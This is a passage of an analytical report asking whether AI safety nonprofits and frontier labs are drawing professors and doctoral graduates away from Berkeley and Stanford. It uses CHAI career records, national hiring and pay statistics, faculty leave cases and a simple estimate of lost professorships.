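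CHAI's former postdocs were more likely to become professors than its doctoral graduates were. Bıyık and Karthika Mohan both did, though neither earned a doctorate at Berkeley. CHAI announced Mohan's post in the same notice as Thanard Kurutach's move to the self-driving car company Cruise. Counting the postdocs with the doctoral graduates would make CHAI look more academic than it is, since people who take a postdoc have usually already decided to try for a professorship.

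### Other groups at Berkeley and Stanford

Jacob Steinhardt's group at Berkeley and Percy Liang's at Stanford could change this conclusion. Both work on the large general-purpose models that the spinouts study. Liang, in *Percy Liang*, says he is interested in what such models make possible and how to build them from first principles. Steinhardt's group matters more because he also runs a spinout, Transluce, and his students could easily follow him there. If several had done so, that would be better evidence of a drain than anything in CHAI's records.

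There is no count of where the graduates went, only a few individual careers. Steinhardt, who has a Stanford doctorate, has both succeeded in academia and been part of a spinout. Ben Plaut, another Stanford graduate, went on to a postdoc at CHAI. With Bıyık and Serina Chang, that makes four people with Stanford doctorates who took academic jobs at Berkeley. A Berkeley roster would not list Stanford graduates who went to a company or a nonprofit, so these four cases cannot show what share of graduates stayed in academia.

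Stanford's IRIS Lab, a robot-learning group that Chelsea Finn leads, offers a rough comparison from outside AI safety. Its *Lab Members* page lists the jobs of former doctoral students. None of the first ten it names is a professor or works at a safety nonprofit. Four are at Google or Google DeepMind, three have founded companies, and the other three are at OpenAI, the Toyota Research Institute and the start-up Generally Intelligent.

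Almost everyone in a Stanford group can therefore leave academia without the spinouts playing a part. But robot learning is in heavy commercial demand, and ten people from one laboratory don't represent Stanford any more than CHAI represents Berkeley. Still, the three founders are evidence that starting an organization soon after a doctorate is fairly common at these universities, so we can't assume Gleave and Hendrycks were headed for professorships just because they were good researchers.

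### What other AI graduates do

In the United States and Canada, the share of new AI doctoral graduates going into academia fell by about a third long before any of the spinouts existed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of statistics on AI, gives the number who entered each sector from 2010 to 2024. The table shows selected years, with academia's share of the three-sector total.

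| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Academia's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 64 | 63 | 7 | 47% |
| 2012 | 101 | 47 | 6 | 31% |
| 2016 | 134 | 63 | 4 | 31% |
| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 5 | 28% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 22% |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 7 | 27% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 33% |

These figures are about industry as a whole, which is mostly companies. They are no guide to how many people join safety nonprofits.

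Between 2011 and 2020, the number of new AI PhDs entering academia hardly changed. Academia's share fell because nearly all of the additional graduates went into industry. These figures don't show the drop in new researchers that "drain" suggests, but universities could still have been losing the best graduates, because a head count doesn't measure quality.

After 2022 the pattern reversed. The number going to industry rose by only eight in two years, while the number going to academia nearly doubled, to the highest figure in the series. Of the 2024 graduates, including those who were self-employed, unemployed or in some other situation, 63% went to industry and 32% to academia. Stanford HAI wrote that this "challenges the narrative that academia is experiencing an exodus of experts". Its summary was wrong to say that industry's share had stayed flat, because the share fell while the number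 stayed flat.

The new figures weaken the claim that AI graduates are abandoning universities. They are much weaker evidence against the worries of Joey Gonzalez and Jennifer Chayes at Berkeley, who were talking about established professors. A university could hire plenty of new PhDs as postdocs and still lose the professors who would supervise them.

The recovery may also have been short. The Computing Research Association (CRA) collects these data in its yearly Taulbee Survey of university departments. Its 2025 results cover all of computing. Among doctoral graduates of American departments that answered every year, the share going into academia fell from 40.1% in 2024 to 33.1% in 2025. Industry's share rose from 54.8% to 61.4%, about where it had been in 2020. One plausible explanation is that technology companies hired less for a couple of years and then increased hiring again. AI graduates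 may have followed a different path from computing graduates in general, but it would be odd if they had become less attractive to companies in 2025.

That fall overstates the change in numbers, because the same departments awarded 16% more computer science doctorates in 2025 than in 2024. If the rest of computing grew at a similar rate, and departments knew the destinations of about the same proportion of graduates in both years, the number entering academia fell by only about 4%.

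CRA's survey has no employment information for 578 of the 2,093 people who earned American computing doctorates in 2025, more than a quarter. Its published table has a single category for academia, so a one-year postdoc counts the same as a tenure-track post. It has no category for nonprofits, so a department whose graduate joins METR has to choose between "industry" and "other/self-employed". Only 37 people were in that last category in 2025, so even if all of them had joined nonprofits, they would have made up 2.4% of the graduates whose jobs were known. Any other graduates who joined nonprofits are counted among the 935 in industry.

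### Do safety graduates leave academia more often?

CHAI's graduates finished between 2017 and 2024. Nationally, over the same years, 28% of new AI doctoral graduates who went to one of the three sectors went into academia, and 70% went into industry. Seven of CHAI's sixteen graduates, or 44%, took first jobs in academia. If each of the sixteen had had only the national chance of doing so, a result at least that high would still have occurred about one time in seven. The difference could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that CHAI's graduates are unusually academic. But there is no sign that they leave academia more readily than others.

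CHAI's graduates seem more likely than AI PhDs nationally to work at nonprofits. Five of CHAI's 18 former students, or 28%, do. The national data have no nonprofit category, so an exact comparison is impossible, but the national share is probably well below 28%. CHAI's graduates are correspondingly less likely to work for a company. This pattern fits the frontier-lab view.

Even if safety-group graduates become academics about as often as AI graduates nationally, the spinouts could still be causing a drain. Students who choose a safety group may want academic careers much more often than other AI students, in which case more of them would have become academics without the spinouts. The career records are not enough to tell whether this is so.

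They do allow a rough upper limit. Suppose all five people at nonprofits would otherwise have become professors. Ten of the 18 graduates, or 56%, would then be in academia. That is about twice the national share for first jobs and would be remarkable for any AI group. Of the four graduates who did become professors, only Sadigh went to Berkeley or Stanford. At that rate, the two universities would have lost one or two professors to the spinouts from among CHAI's graduates since 2021. The same calculation for the six people at frontier labs gives a slightly larger loss. Including Steinhardt's and Liang's graduates could raise both numbers.

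## Which professors left, and for whom

When a professor leaves, Berkeley or Stanford loses an adviser it already had, while a graduate who skips academia might have become a professor at any university. At least seven people at the two schools have taken outside jobs that bear on AI safety or on how society handles AI. Six of them went to frontier labs. The seventh, Jacob Steinhardt, runs a safety nonprofit and has kept his Berkeley post.

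| Name | University post | Outside employer | Since | Status at the university |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anca Dragan | Associate professor, Berkeley | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | On leave as of July 2025 |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Associate professor, Berkeley | Transluce | 2024 | Holds both posts |
| Dawn Song | Professor, Berkeley | Meta, after Virtue AI | Summer 2026 | Unclear |
| Sanmi Koyejo | Assistant professor, Stanford | Meta, after Virtue AI | July 2026 | Unclear |
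| Jelani Nelson | Professor and department chair, Berkeley | Anthropic | – | Industrial leave; gave up the chair |
| Chad Jones | Professor, Stanford business school | Anthropic Institute | 2026 | On leave |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Director of a research center at Stanford | Anthropic | August 2026 | Gave up the directorship |

There is no report that any of the six professors has resigned. But a leave can deprive a department of an adviser for longer than a resignation would, because a professor on leave still holds the post and the department usually can't offer it to anyone else. If a professor resigns after a two-year leave and the department then takes two years to hire a replacement, it goes four years without an adviser in that post, twice as long as if the professor had resigned at the start.

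Dragan, Steinhardt, Song and Koyejo do technical work on making AI systems safe or secure, so their moves matter most to a student looking for a safety adviser. Nelson designs algorithms for very large data sets. Jones is an economist who has written about how much existential risk a society should accept in exchange for faster growth, and Cuéllar works on law and policy. The table omits Andrew Hall, whom The News International named alongside Jones as away from Stanford this year, because a year's absence does not necessarily mean a job at an AI company.

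### Dragan's leave at Google DeepMind

Of the professors at frontier labs, Dragan has been away the longest. In *Optimized Misalignment*, a short talk that FAR.AI put online, Dragan (2023) announced that she was taking leave from Berkeley to become director of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. She had been a professor for eight years and had started with robots because those were the machines that needed aligning at the time. Now that AI was becoming more capable, she wanted to "contribute alignment work in industry as well". Her new job covered risks from then-current models and from systems several generations later.

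The rest of Dragan's talk was about her Berkeley research. An AI system meant to do what people want has to infer their wishes from what they say and do, so it needs a model of how people behave. The usual model treats people as roughly rational but prone to random mistakes. Dragan said this model is wrong, and that even a tiny error in just the wrong place can make the system learn a disastrously wrong goal. She also had a more hopeful result, that under certain assumptions, which probably don't quite hold for real people, a better model of human behavior guarantees a better estimate of what people want.

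A professor and a few students can do mathematical work like this without a company's computers, so at least part of her research did not require a frontier lab. Her next idea was to use what large models have learned about human behavior, which may well be easier at Google.

Berkeley lost an adviser with a good record of training future professors. Two of the four CHAI graduates who became professors, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jaime Fernández Fisac, worked with her as students.

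She also used the talk to recruit for the safety team Google DeepMind was building up in the Bay Area, where she would be based. Of CHAI's three graduates at Google DeepMind, only Scott Emmons could have followed her there, because the other two had chosen the company before her announcement.

Her biography on the conference-talk site Underline still described her as on leave in July 2025, nineteen months after the announcement. If Berkeley gave her two years, the leave ended around December 2025, and she has since returned, resigned or received an extension.

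### Steinhardt's two jobs

Steinhardt is the only one of the seven who went to a nonprofit, and he still runs his Berkeley group. His biographies, such as the Hertz Foundation's, list his titles but not how many courses he teaches or how many students he takes on. Running a fast-growing nonprofit is normally a full-time job, so he probably has less time for Berkeley than he had before 2024. He could have lost anywhere from a day a week to nearly all of his time there. The number of doctoral students he has admitted each fall since 2024 would be much better evidence than his job title.

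Even if Steinhardt now gives Berkeley only half his time, the university hasn't necessarily lost half a professor to Transluce. He was once a postdoc at OpenAI and could presumably have gone back to a frontier lab. Suppose that without Transluce he would have been equally likely to work at Berkeley full time or to take full leave to join a lab. Berkeley would then have had half his time on average, the same as now. Transluce has therefore caused a drain only if he was more likely to have stayed, and it has kept him partly on campus if he was more likely to have left.

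### From Virtue AI to Meta

Meta hired Dawn Song of Berkeley, Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of Illinois, three of the four professors who founded the safety company Virtue AI, along with other members of its team. For about two years before that, the founders seemed to have started the company without leaving the faculty. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) broke the news on June 25, based on an internal Meta post. It did not name the fourth founder, Carlos Guestrin of Stanford, among the hires.

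Song, Li and Koyejo went to Meta Superintelligence Labs, the part of the company that develops its most advanced models. According to the internal post, they joined to keep Meta's products and increasingly capable agents "safe, reliable, and trustworthy". Song and Li report to Nat Friedman, an executive there, and Koyejo reports to Rob Fergus, who heads FAIR, Meta's fundamental research lab.

It is unclear what positions Song and Koyejo will hold at their universities. Zhang wrote in July that it was uncertain whether Koyejo would keep teaching or go on full leave. There is some reason to think Koyejo might keep a post at Stanford. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) names FAIR as one of the labs that used to let established academics stay at their universities at least part time to teach and train doctoral students. But Koyejo is an assistant professor, and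 a long absence is riskier for someone who has not yet come up for tenure.

Koyejo's group does work closer to that of the spinouts than most of Stanford's safety center does. According to Stanford University, the group works on the science of evaluating AI systems, holding algorithms accountable and machine learning that protects privacy. METR and Transluce also evaluate AI systems, so a student who hoped to learn evaluation at Stanford has more reason to care about this move than about the loss of someone who works on aircraft.

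Virtue AI caused a drain only if Song and Koyejo would have stayed at their universities without it, which is possible. Axios described the deal as the latest case of an AI company hiring a start-up's team without taking the whole start-up, as Meta had done with Dreamer in March. A team that already works together is more attractive to Meta than two professors who would each have to build one, and the founders may have got used to working off campus. But both were already leading researchers in AI security, and Meta could have approached them at their universities.

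Of the seven moves, theirs are the only ones in which a spinout may have led to a full departure. That spinout was a business, and its founders had a commercial reason to accept an offer.

### Anthropic and the wider wave

Nelson stepped down as chair of Berkeley's department of electrical engineering and computer sciences (EECS) to join Anthropic on industrial leave. No safety group lost its leader, but he had been running the department that would have to replace Dragan or Song if either resigned.

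Jones joined the Anthropic Institute, which studies AI's effects on society. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*, a reprint of a July 2026 Washington Post article, reported that Jones and three other professors hired by AI companies had taken leave rather than resigned. The article also gave a reason to doubt that economists learn much more inside these companies. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research team for a time and left in May, said the kind of internal data companies share is less useful for predicting job losses than outsiders may assume.

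Cuéllar left his post as director of the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, at Stanford, to lead Anthropic's policy work and government relations. He also took leave from a second post. Social Science Space's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quoted the chair of the center's board, Abby Smith Rumsey, who called the change a surprise, especially given his "very short tenure" as director. Because he gave up the directorship, the center could start looking for a successor at once.

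The Atlantic counted at least 22 professors who left or took leave for four AI companies in 2026, many of them formally for two years. The count excludes professors who went to nonprofits. Zhang's summary of The Information's reporting includes examples from other universities, such as Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California, who went to Google DeepMind in March on academic leave, and Maissam Barkeshli, who joined Anthropic in July. Professors began leaving for companies such as Google about fifteen years ago, when deep learning and self-driving software began to grow rapidly, and departures accelerated again with the generative AI boom.

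Twenty-two departures is not a large number by itself. *Attention and Money Is All You Need* found that the share of academic AI researchers who moved to jobs outside universities each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% through the 2010s and into the early 2020s. At the higher rate, about 22 of every 650 would leave each year.

The people leaving now may be more senior than those who left before. Among researchers under 40, 6.6% left academia in 2021, about twice the rate for all ages, so older researchers must have left much less often. If many people as senior as Nelson and Jones are now leaving, the pattern has changed since then. But newspapers are more likely to report the departure of a department chair than that of a postdoc, so a list of well-known names would look senior in any year.

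Pay is part of the explanation, and it favors the frontier labs over the spinouts. In 2021, the top 1% of AI researchers in industry earned about $1.94 million, against $392,000 for the top 1% in universities, both in 2015 dollars. A nonprofit funded by donations would struggle to pay close to the industry figure.

### Frontier labs and spinouts compared

The next table estimates how much working time each employer has taken from the safety faculty, up to early December 2026. By head count, the spinouts look almost irrelevant, with six people at frontier labs and one at a nonprofit. But a head count counts a few months at Meta the same as three years at Google DeepMind, and it leaves out the time professors gave to Virtue AI while still on campus.

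| Professors | Employer | Years each | Assumed share of their time | Professor-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragan | Google DeepMind | 3 | All | 3.0 |
| Song, Koyejo | Meta | 0.4 | All | 0.8 |
| Steinhardt | Transluce | 2 | Half | 1.0 |
| Song, Koyejo, Guestrin | Virtue AI | 2 | One day in five | 1.2 |

On these assumptions, frontier labs have taken 3.8 professor-years and spinouts 2.2, more than a third of the total. The shares of time are guesses, and the first row depends on Dragan still being away. If Song and Koyejo have each kept half of their university work, the labs' total falls to 3.4.

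Not all of this time is a drain. Universities commonly let professors spend about a day a week on outside work, and Virtue AI's founders might otherwise have spent that day advising another company. Excluding their time, the spinouts have taken one professor-year, all of it Steinhardt's, and whether even that counts as a drain depends on what he would have done without Transluce. If nobody changes jobs, the gap between the frontier labs and the spinouts will widen in 2027, when the labs will take another three professor-years from these groups and Transluce will take half of one.

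The career records showed CHAI's former students almost evenly divided between nonprofits and frontier labs, but no professor at either university appears to have left for a nonprofit full time. The evidence for the frontier-lab view is therefore stronger for professors than for graduates. The list could be missing someone, since a move to a small nonprofit would get less press than one to Meta. But so few professors at the two universities work mainly on the safety of general-purpose AI that colleagues would probably notice if one left.

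Where professors go also affects how much they publish. *Attention and Money Is All You Need* reports that researchers who left universities for good published about 65% fewer papers a year than similar researchers who moved between universities. Most of those who left went to companies, so the figure is a better guide to how much Dragan or Koyejo might publish than to how much Steinhardt might.

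### How many professors come back

Joey Gonzalez predicted that most colleagues on leave will stay in industry. He works alongside some of them and may know their plans, but he gave no figures, and someone who began a two-year leave in 2026 doesn't have to decide until 2028.

The closest figure to a return rate comes from *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, which links the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to American payroll records from 2001 to 2021. About 70% of those who left academia remained in industry over the following five years, so up to 30% went back. At that rate, up to about seven of the Atlantic's 22 professors would return.

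The number who return could easily be higher. The study counts anyone who has published a paper as a researcher, so its leavers include doctoral students and postdocs who, unlike professors on leave, had no permanent job to return to. If professors on leave were twice as likely to return as the study's leavers, thirteen of the 22 would come back, and Gonzalez would be wrong about "most".

The study assigns people to whichever job pays them most, so it can't distinguish a professor who has resigned from one who is on leave at Google, or from one who still teaches part time but earns more from a company. Some of those who returned were probably professors whose leave had ended as planned. The study also counts any employer outside higher education as "industry", so a researcher's move to FAR.AI would count as a move to industry.

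Conditions have also changed since 2021, mostly in ways that make Gonzalez's prediction more likely to come true. Top researchers can now get offers far higher than any in those records.

Fei-Fei Li took leave from Stanford to lead AI at Google Cloud, and later returned. Yann LeCun gave up full-time academic work at New York University to run AI research at what is now Meta. Geoffrey Hinton joined Google in 2013 and became an emeritus professor at Toronto. All three moves came before the present boom, and people remember them because the professors were already well known.

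FAIR and other labs also used to offer academics a part-time arrangement as an alternative to leaving. Some academics told Fortune they had seen no change in how common it is, while New York University's Bari thought competition for talent had made it rarer. The payroll records suggest that outside work in general was growing until at least 2021, since AI academics got a rising share of their income from second jobs after 2017. Those records miss most consulting fees, so the real amount of outside work was higher.

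A department might reasonably prefer a professor who is on campus a day or two a week to one who leaves for two years and may not return. Steinhardt's arrangement keeps him on campus part-time, and as chief executive he has more control over his hours than most employees of a frontier lab.

### New faculty at Berkeley

Berkeley has been hiring too. Sayash Kapoor, known for his work on evaluating AI agents and for arguing, with Arvind Narayanan, that AI is a "normal technology", will join its School of Information in fall 2027. Another assistant professor is due to start in EECS and statistics, Steinhardt's two departments, in January 2027. Emma Pierson and Serina Chang, both on CHAI's faculty list, also arrived fairly recently.

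The four arrivals outnumber Dragan, Song and Nelson, who are away, but professors aren't interchangeable. None of those three appears to have resigned, so the arrivals aren't taking their posts, and Berkeley would have a larger faculty than before if all three came back.

The match in subject is much poorer. Pierson works mainly on health care and inequality, and Chang on modeling how large populations behave, so neither is an obvious substitute for Dragan as an adviser on alignment. Kapoor's research is closer to the work of METR and Transluce. He could plausibly have joined a nonprofit like those, so his choice of Berkeley is weak evidence that universities can still recruit people the spinouts might want. But he arrives almost four years after Dragan announced her leave, and that gap covers most of a doctorate.

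None of these appointments helps Stanford, where a student who wants to study AI evaluation may now have to seek out someone like Percy Liang instead of Koyejo.

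## Whether the graduates would have become professors

Professorships are scarce, as people who think the loss is small point out. But they also assume that someone equally useful will take the post a spinout's recruit would have held. That is much less certain in AI safety, because departments seldom set out to hire a safety researcher.

### How many posts there are

The departments that answered the latest Taulbee Survey awarded 1,909 doctorates in computer science in 2025, 1,769 of them in the United States and the rest in Canada. With computer engineering and information science, the total in the Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs* is 2,198. The real number is higher because only about 73% of US institutions answer the survey on average, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025).

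Departments also reported how many professors they tried to hire. The table gives the results from the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*.

| Rank | Posts departments tried to fill | Filled | Left vacant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant professor | 388 | 303 | 85 |
| Associate professor | 46 | 26 | 20 |
| Full professor | 43 | 31 | 12 |

New graduates can realistically compete only for assistant professorships, and departments filled about one of these for every seven new doctorates. These figures cover all of computing and don't include the spinouts or the frontier labs.

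The survey doesn't give the share of graduates who take tenure-track posts, but the hiring figures allow an estimate. Of the 218 new assistant professors whose origins departments reported, 38% had been postdocs, 34% came from another school and 17% came straight from a doctorate. If the same proportions hold for all 303 new assistant professors, about 50 people went directly from a doctorate to a professorship, or between 2% and 3% of the year's graduates. Including the former postdocs brings the total to about 165 first professorships, or 8% of the year's graduates. Many of those postdocs must have finished their doctorates a few years earlier, when classes were smaller, and the share is about 11% for a class the size of 2020's.

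The average computing graduate has roughly a one-in-ten chance of becoming a professor at a research university. The chance is higher for those who apply, because the one-in-ten figure includes many graduates who never wanted the job.

A wider count makes posts look less scarce. Wills (2024), in *Analysis of Current and Future Computer Science Needs via Advertised Faculty Searches*, found 423 institutions advertising 865 tenure-track posts in computer science for 2024. That is about one post for every three new doctorates, even allowing for the departments missing from the Taulbee Survey. But many of the 423 institutions probably don't award computing doctorates. Professors at those institutions can teach undergraduates about AI safety but can't train the next safety PhDs, and the compounding view is mainly about that training.

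Competition for faculty jobs has increased since 2020. Over five years, the number of computer science doctorates rose by 51% in departments that answered the survey every year, while the number of assistant professors rose by only 20%. In 2025, the number of assistant professors fell by 6.6%, and the higher ranks shrank too. Departments expect to have about 11.5% more assistant professors next year, which may be optimistic after a year of decline. Graduates in the early 2030s could face less competition, since new doctoral enrollment in computer science fell by 15% in 2025, according to the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*.

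The vacancies count somewhat against the view that the loss is small. If seven people graduate for every post, a department should easily find someone else, yet 22% of the assistant professorships stayed empty. In 46% of the responses about unfilled posts of all kinds, departments said candidates had turned down their offers. In another 21%, they said they had not found anyone who met their goals, and in 15% they were still searching. Private universities, such as Stanford, filled 86 of 122 assistant professorships, and public ones, such as Berkeley, filled 217 of 266.

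A department that loses its first choice therefore doesn't always hire its second. By the time the first choice declines, the second may have accepted another job, or the department may prefer to wait a year. But a graduate who goes to a spinout without applying for professorships doesn't hold up a search, because the department just has one fewer applicant. So spinouts should cause fewer vacancies than the survey suggests, unless the people they recruit already have faculty offers.

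Few of the openings came from professors leaving for jobs outside academia. Of the 267 faculty losses that departments reported, 105 were retirements, 101 were moves to other academic posts and 20 were moves to non-academic posts. The survey has no separate figure for professors on industrial leave, who may not count as losses at all. It was also too early to capture most of the 2026 departures.

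### Openings for safety researchers

Berkeley and Stanford advertised several professorships in late 2025, none with AI safety in the title. The largest batch was in Berkeley's EECS department. UC Berkeley's *Assistant Professor* (2025) invited applications for up to seven tenure-track posts there and gave "overall originality and promise" priority over the candidate's subject. The department was also running two focused searches, one in quantum computing and one in "AI, Inequality, and Society", which covers algorithmic fairness, the economy, education and large language models. Someone who evaluates language models could reasonably apply for the latter, but someone who works on the mathematics of alignment would do better in the general search.

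Berkeley's School of Information came closest to advertising a safety professorship. UC Berkeley's *Assistant/Associate/Full Professor* (2025) announces a search at any rank in "Digital Security, Safety, and Trust". Sayash Kapoor's appointment at the same school may have come from this search. Berkeley's College of Engineering was hiring in "Engineering + AI", but the description Orponen (2025) relayed in *UC Berkeley Faculty Search* was about using AI to advance engineering.

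Stanford's computer science department had one junior tenure-track opening, and its job posting, *Computer Science Assistant or untenured Associate Professor*, invited applicants from all areas of the field and from interdisciplinary work involving computer science. Other universities' searches were similarly broad, though the University of Maryland's *Assistant Professor, Associate Professor, Professor* particularly encouraged applicants in cybersecurity and computer systems. New York University expects several tenure-track openings in computer science for fall 2027, according to NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *Available Faculty Positions*.

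Berkeley did advertise one job with AI safety in its title, a research post at CHAI paying between $124,200 and $156,000. UC Berkeley's *Assistant Research Scientist AI Safety Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* listed it as a one-year appointment, with an extension if performance and funding allowed. The post is not tenure-track, so it would do little to replace a lost adviser. A graduate would have some reason to prefer a job at a spinout, which may also depend on donations but doesn't necessarily limit the job to a year.

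A broad search helps an individual safety researcher, who can apply for any of the seven posts in EECS. But if that researcher doesn't apply, the advertisement doesn't require the department to look for another safety candidate.

### The hiring freezes of 2025

Both universities announced hiring freezes in 2025, when the federal government was threatening to cut research funding. If the freezes had covered professors, some graduates might have joined spinouts because no university could hire them, and the spinouts would not have taken those graduates from academia.

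Stanford University (2025) told employees in February that its hiring freeze "does not apply to faculty positions". Staff jobs fully funded by outside research grants were also exempt, which may have protected some of the engineers and research scientists AI groups depend on. In June, Stanford University's *Update on the 2025-26 budget* (2025) announced a $140 million cut in general funds. The staff freeze would continue, and the university expected to keep hiring faculty, perhaps somewhat more slowly. It also promised to preserve five years of funding for doctoral students.

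On March 19, the University of California's president, Michael Drake, announced a broader, systemwide hiring freeze, which the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported as a pause on all hiring. But each campus could decide how to apply it, as three UC Riverside administrators told their staff in *Campus response to systemwide hiring freeze* (Jeske, Najera and Watkins, 2025).

The campuses made different choices. UC Davis kept its normal process for hiring professors but expected to hire fewer than in recent years, according to its *UC-Wide Hiring Freeze In Response to Fiscal Challenges*. UC Santa Barbara (2025) continued the academic searches it considered critical and asked deans to request only their most urgent posts for the following year. UCLA went furthest, pausing new faculty hiring in August after the government suspended some of its research funding, according to Brockenbrow's (2025) *UCLA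 pauses new faculty hiring, will consolidate IT teams following funding cuts*.

Berkeley seems to have continued hiring, at least in computing. EECS opened a search for up to seven assistant professors in October 2025, almost seven months after Drake's announcement. UC Berkeley's *Assistant/ Associate/ Full Professor* (2024) advertised only three posts in the same department, one of them open to any rank. The department may not fill every post it advertises, but a search for up to seven professors is hard to reconcile with a strict freeze on hiring them.

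The freezes are therefore a poor explanation for why graduates of the two universities went to spinouts. They also came too late to affect most of the people in CHAI's records, where the latest known finishing date is in 2024.

### Pay at companies and universities

Even a graduate who could get a professorship may not take it. *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, which the economist Ufuk Akcigit and three co-authors released in March 2026, has the best evidence on what AI researchers give up by staying at a university. Most earlier studies relied on publication records or surveys, which lose track of researchers who stop publishing after they leave. The paper avoids this problem by using payroll records.

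They took authors' names and institutions from Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of academic papers. They matched the names to anonymous personal identifiers at the US Census Bureau and the institutions to the Bureau's register of employers. They then used payroll data to find which of the possible matches had worked for the employer named on the paper. This method matched 63% of the author-paper pairs. The economists counted people as AI researchers if they had published more papers in AI and closely related topics than in any other field, which gave 42,000 people to follow from 2001 to 2021.

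The share of these researchers who worked in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Universities did not necessarily shrink, because the field was growing quickly. About 7,500 of the researchers worked in industry at some point in the first decade, and about 18,000 did in the next. The study counts nonprofits as industry, but the spinouts cannot have contributed to the rise because none of them existed in 2019.

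Pay rose much faster in industry than at universities, especially for people at the top. The figures in the table are in 2015 dollars.

| Top 1% of AI researchers | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
| Academia | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Industry pay as a multiple of academic pay | 2.0 | 4.9 |

The industry figures may even be too low, since payroll records leave out unexercised stock options and capital gains.

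Very few new graduates will earn close to $1.94 million, so the averages are a better guide to their choice. Between 2011 and 2021, men averaged $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in academia, while women averaged $113,000 and $77,000. The academic averages include doctoral students and adjuncts, so the gap for professors is smaller. Researchers who left academia later earned 63% more than similar researchers who moved between universities, compared with 23% more among scientists in general.

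Berkeley's advertised scale for an assistant professor in EECS runs from $107,100 to $157,800 for nine months, though the department can pay more to meet competition. Professors can often add summer pay from research grants. A new professor at Berkeley is well paid by most standards, but earns far less than a researcher whom several AI companies want.

After 2017, the share of academic AI researchers under 40 who left each year for large, long-established firms rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the share who left for all other employers stayed at about 2.6%. Those other employers would include any nonprofit as small as the spinouts, but also OpenAI, which was six years old when the data end. Smaller or younger employers were therefore already hiring a steady share of young academics before most of the spinouts opened. Some people now at spinouts might have gone to employers like those instead.

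The 65% fall in papers among people who left for industry comes from comparing them with people of similar age, in the same field, who moved between universities in the same year. Akcigit and his colleagues chose this group rather than people who stayed put because anyone willing to change jobs may differ from those who aren't. Three years after the move, the leavers' chance of publishing any paper in a given year had also fallen by 30 percentage points relative to that group, and they received more than six times as many patents. The moves took place between 2004 and 2018.

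A nonprofit has little reason to file patents, so the same pattern may not hold at a spinout. The leavers published less of their research, but that doesn't show the research was worse.

### What AI graduates want

None of these figures include spinout salaries. American charities have to list the pay of their officers and best-paid employees in their tax returns, so someone could compare pay at several spinouts with pay at Berkeley and Stanford, but nobody seems to have done so. *Career Preferences of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020) provides the closest available evidence, from a survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The survey is about nonprofits in general and is older than any of the spinouts.

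The researchers found email addresses for 2,325 people who had written AI dissertations at top-ranked American programs between 2014 and 2018. Of these, 254 (11%) completed the survey between November 2019 and January 2020. The graduates rated academia as unattractive on pay and benefits, and nonprofits as even less attractive. If this is true of the spinouts, few people leave a university for one to earn more. It may not be true of all of them, since Transluce says it wins recruits from top AI labs, which must be difficult on an ordinary charity salary.

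When they started their doctorates, 80% of the respondents were interested in a career in American academia and 60% in one in the private sector (they could choose up to three paths). When surveyed, just over half worked in academia, including in temporary posts, and 38% worked in the private sector. Interest in an academic career at the start of a doctorate is therefore common, but a poor predictor of who becomes a professor.

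Among respondents, 75% said they would consider a future job in academia, 68% at a large company, 44% at a small company and 34% at a nonprofit. Nonprofits may have come last because respondents were unfamiliar with them. Fewer than one in five had ever heard from a nonprofit recruiter, whereas a graduate who works on AI safety in 2026 has probably heard from several such recruiters.

The CSET survey's sample may lean towards people who like universities. In Stanford HAI's figures for all new AI doctorates, only 31% of those entering the three main sectors in 2016 went into academia, well below the share in the survey. Graduates of top programs may be more likely to stay in academia, but the gap could also come from how the researchers found people. They looked for email addresses in public profiles, and academics tend to have public web pages that list them. The researchers checked that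 the sample was representative by gender, nationality and country of work, but this wouldn't correct for a lean towards academics.

The respondents cared most about room to grow, good colleagues, interesting technical problems and the freedom to pursue their own research. Between 64% and 70% called each of these extremely important, while about half said the same of salary. They gave academia its best ratings for colleagues, technical problems and research freedom, so many AI graduates had good reasons to want a professorship despite the pay.

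Nonprofits got their highest rating for social impact and were also rated well for colleagues. About half of the respondents called social impact extremely important in a future job, though it had mattered less when they chose their first job after the doctorate. Students who choose to work on AI safety probably care about it more than most. A safety nonprofit offers them social impact and colleagues who share their interests, so it may be a closer substitute for a university than nonprofits were for the graduates in the survey. If so, the spinouts could be drawing people who would have stayed in academia, even though other employers would usually offer higher pay.

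### An estimate of the loss

A simple formula puts these considerations together:

Posts lost = N × p × (1 − r)

N is the number of graduates working at spinouts, and p is the chance that each would have taken a professorship if the spinouts had not existed. The value of p already accounts for alternatives such as joining a frontier lab. The last term, r, is the chance that another safety researcher would have filled the post instead. The result is the expected number of safety professorships lost at all universities, not only at Berkeley and Stanford.

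CHAI's records supply an N of 5. The other two inputs in the next table are illustrative, since nobody has measured either.

| Chance of a professorship (p) | Posts lost if r = 0.5 | Posts lost if r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 1.35 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Academia would lose one professorship for every four groups of graduates like this one at the low end, and almost three per group at the high end.

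The lowest value of p is close to the rate for computing graduates in general. CHAI's graduates have done better. Of the thirteen not at nonprofits, four (31%) became professors. If the five at nonprofits would have done as well, the middle row is about right. For p to be 0.6, they would have to have been about twice as likely as the others to become professors.

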